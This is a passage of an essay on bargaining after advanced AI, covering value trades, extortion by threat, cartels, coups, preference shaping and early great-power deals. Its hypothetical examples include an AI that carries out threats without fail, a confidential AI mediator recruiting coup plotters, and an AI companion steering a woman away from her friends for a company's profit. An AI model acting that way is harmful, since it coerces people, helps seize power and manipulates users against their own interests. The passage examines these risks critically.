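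Suppose the environmentalists own 90% of both the Earth and the galaxies, and the utilitarians own 10% of both. Each group divides 100 points between the Earth and the galaxies according to how much it cares about each. The environmentalists give the Earth 90 points and the galaxies 10, while the utilitarians give the Earth 1 and the galaxies 99. The utilitarians then trade their share of the Earth for most of the environmentalists' galaxies.

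| | Environmentalists' score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90 | 10 |
| Environmentalists get all of the Earth and 20% of the galaxies | 92 | 79 |

A group with a tenth of the resources gets almost four fifths of what it wanted, and the majority gains too. But the trade works only because the environmentalists care little about the galaxies. If they also gave the galaxies 99 points, there would be nothing to trade, and the utilitarians would stay at 10 points.

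Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such conflicts will become more common as people get richer. Once people have satisfied the wants that run out, they will spend more on the ones that don't, and some may want ever more galaxies just to own them. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from a 5% return on their wealth, but they give away only around $50 billion. (Their giving is a larger share of what they spend, since they reinvest most of their income.)

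Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. This is harder when the groups' goals are similar but incompatible. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The optimistic case also depends on binding contracts, easy negotiation and a wide enough distribution of power that people with good values have something to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways it could fail: a few people might take control, competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, false ideas might spread because they are catchy, and early decisions might rule out the best futures. A majority might also ban what a minority values most. They compare this to laws against psychedelic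 drugs, because most people don't value the drugs but a minority values them highly.

MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of the value it could have. Partly because of the arguments for trade, he now guesses 5% to 10%, though he calls the risk of vast suffering a big caveat. This estimate is still low, and it depends on his assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. Someone who thinks that a peaceful world without poverty or disease would already achieve most of the possible value has more reason to be satisfied with what ordinary bargaining could achieve.

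### Paying people not to do harm

Paul ate meat because he liked it. But someone who knew that Victoria paid people to give up meat might start eating it just to get paid to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more extreme version, in which Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources.

Suppose Alice demands 30. Mistreating the animals would cost her 2, and Bob would consider it as bad as losing 50.

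| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays | +30 | −30 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −2 | −50 |

If Alice can't commit to her threat, Bob should refuse, because once he has refused, carrying it out would lose her 2 and gain her nothing. But if she can hand the decision to an AI that will certainly carry out the threat, Bob's best choice is to pay. Both prefer that agreement to the threat being carried out, so it is a Pareto improvement in a narrow sense. But this is only because Alice has made Bob's disagreement point worse, and he would be better off if she had never been able to threaten him.

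Bob could bind himself never to pay. Suppose nine out of ten people do this, but Alice can't tell which ones. If she threatens ten people, she gets 30 from the one who pays and spends 18 carrying out the other nine threats, which leaves her with 12. If finding and contacting each person costs her 2, she loses 8 overall and has no reason to threaten anyone. If AI reduces that cost to 1, she gains 2, while her ten victims lose 480 in total. Cheaper bargaining makes the threats profitable, and firmer commitment on both sides means Alice carries out most of them.

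Even rare threats could ruin the future if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. In a footnote to their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as equally large good things, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If they count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do.

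One remedy is to ban such threats. Most legal systems already punish extortion and threats of violence. But Alice might threaten to do something legal, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect it would be very hard to define the line between a threat and a hard bargain. Some people might also reject a ban because they would profit from making threats.

People could also make their refusal to pay public before anyone threatens them. If Alice can see that Bob will never pay, she gains nothing by threatening him. This fails if Alice commits to carrying out her threat before Bob makes his refusal public, or without checking whether he has.

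The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed giving AIs "surrogate goals". Bob's delegate would treat some harmless event, such as the creation of a particular useless object, as if it were as bad as the mistreatment of animals. Alice could then threaten to create the object instead. She might still get her 30, but if Bob's delegate refused, no animals would suffer. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the delegate would pay as much to prevent the harmless event as to prevent the mistreatment, and have no reason to prefer the original threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to have solved the problem, but they think preventing such threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

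### Agreements against everyone else

Alice needs Bob's agreement to get paid, but other harmful deals can be made without the victim's agreement. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them £8. Of their 200 customers, 150 would pay up to £15 and the other 50 would pay up to £11. Competition keeps the price at £9, so the shops make £200 between them. If they agree to charge £14, they lose those 50 customers but make £900. The shops gain £700, and their customers lose £850.

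Such cartels are often unstable, because each shop can secretly undercut the other. Ash and Birch have the same problem when they try to be careful. AIs that could check whether Ash was testing its models could also check whether a shop was keeping its prices high, and they could hold deposits for either agreement. Coup plotters also have trouble trusting each other, because an officer who approaches the wrong colleague may go to prison, and nobody wants to be the only one who turns up. A confidential AI mediator could find willing officers and commit each to act only if enough others did.

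The same tools can help the victims. Customers could organise a boycott, and officials loyal to the constitution could promise each other to resist a coup. But they have to know about the plan first, and the plotters can choose when to act. Tools that keep agreements secret are therefore more dangerous than tools that help people negotiate in public. Societies could introduce the public tools first and require confidential ones to check for crimes, although this creates a risk of surveillance.

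Some outsiders can't organise. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and no delegate speaks for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people might also create digital minds designed never to complain about being servants. People who don't exist yet can't object either. Someone like Victoria can bargain on behalf of these outsiders, but then their treatment depends on how many people care about them and how much those people can pay.

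### Where the wishes come from

A faithful delegate gets its principal what she wants, but other people may have influenced what she wants. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that nearly all purely economic solutions ignore where human preferences come from. He calls this omission their "Achilles heel" and treats it as separate from the problem that companies and states have more power than individuals.

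*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he is sceptical of other parts of the paper. A way of life that left everyone unable to work couldn't last long. Once AI does the work, that limit disappears, and harmful ways of life could spread much further.

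Imagine a woman who spends most evenings with her friends. A company that profits from her attention sells her an AI companion, which gradually leads her to prefer it to her friends. Her loyal AI delegate now bargains for more time with the companion, because that is what she wants. She agreed to every step, but she would have refused if someone had described the result at the start. Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't settle whether the delegate should serve her earlier wishes or her current ones. She could tell the delegate in advance to warn her when someone profits from changing her mind, but she would have to see the danger before her wishes changed.

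Competition and political pressure can also change what people value. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example to show that agreement on values may come from pressure rather than better reasons. They also discuss a more hopeful kind of selection, in which altruists gain influence because they save more for the future, though selfish or misguided people can also be patient enough to save.

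Outside influence isn't always bad. British pressure helped to end slavery in other countries, and everyone gets some of their values from other people. AI advisers could also help people examine their wishes and find mistakes. But two people who start with similar views could end up far apart after much more reflection, as two walkers would after 100 miles if they set off in slightly different directions. Many people may not want this kind of help. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong.

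### Agreeing before anyone knows enough

If people's wishes may be mistaken, it seems wise for them to put off permanent agreements until they understand more. Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that waiting can also remove the chance to reach a good agreement. Nobody can insure a house after it has burned down, and two great powers may be unable to agree on a fair split once they know which will win.

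He imagines that the United States and China are racing for an AI advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Like Drexler, he assumes that each side values every doubling of its resources equally. With even odds, each side would value the race as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement that gives them 5,000 each is far better for both. As the odds become more unequal, the range of agreements that both sides would prefer to racing shrinks.

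| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today, but both expect to learn next year that one of them has a 90% chance. Waiting would reduce the amount left to share by more than a third, whichever side is favored. Both sides would accept an equal split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. An early deal would also leave more than one power, so the future wouldn't depend entirely on a single ruler's values.

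Moorhouse thinks early deals might even help people with the right moral views. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some moral theory is correct, and Ava believes that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if it is, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's average rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040 on her own scale. They have to make the deal before they know the answer, because afterwards one of them would have no reason to agree to it.

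Someone would have to decide whether the theory was correct, and Moorhouse suggests an AI that Ava and Ben both trust. The systems METR's staff tested were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so systems like them may not be reliable enough for this. Ava and Ben could agree to use a future model, but they would be agreeing to trust its judgment before it exists.

Moorhouse accepts that people may sign early deals they later recognise as foolish. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Such mistakes would be even harder to recover from if people could no longer earn money by working.

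He suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or the law might stop them from committing more than, say, 10% of their future resources. A later and wiser AI could also cancel a deal if it had been clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. None of these safeguards is completely reliable, and strict ones would also block some good deals. He would start with a few of the most promising agreements, particularly those that share power between states.

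Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, his summary of the paper, proposed quite different agreements. One worried that two rival powers in space might threaten or fight each other, and preferred a single AI that the United States and China would build jointly and that would represent both countries' values. Michael Dickens answered that if the two governments could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligent AI until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. Under Dickens's proposal, the governments would have to settle much less about the distant future, though they would still have to verify that neither was cheating.

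Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser people or AIs work out the details later. Another reader thought some future agents might not need an early agreement, because they could decide to compensate the unlucky as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand. Both ideas would avoid locking in today's mistakes, but they rely on the winner being fair when it no longer has to be. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that powerful parties have often broken their earlier promises.

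Parties could limit the damage by agreeing to review the deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if two great powers know their deal will soon expire, each has a reason to race for a stronger position before the new talks. Letting an AI cancel unwise deals creates a similar problem, because a power that has pulled ahead will want the AI to find that sharing was a mistake. Either safeguard would help correct errors but could also help the stronger side escape an agreement meant to restrain it.
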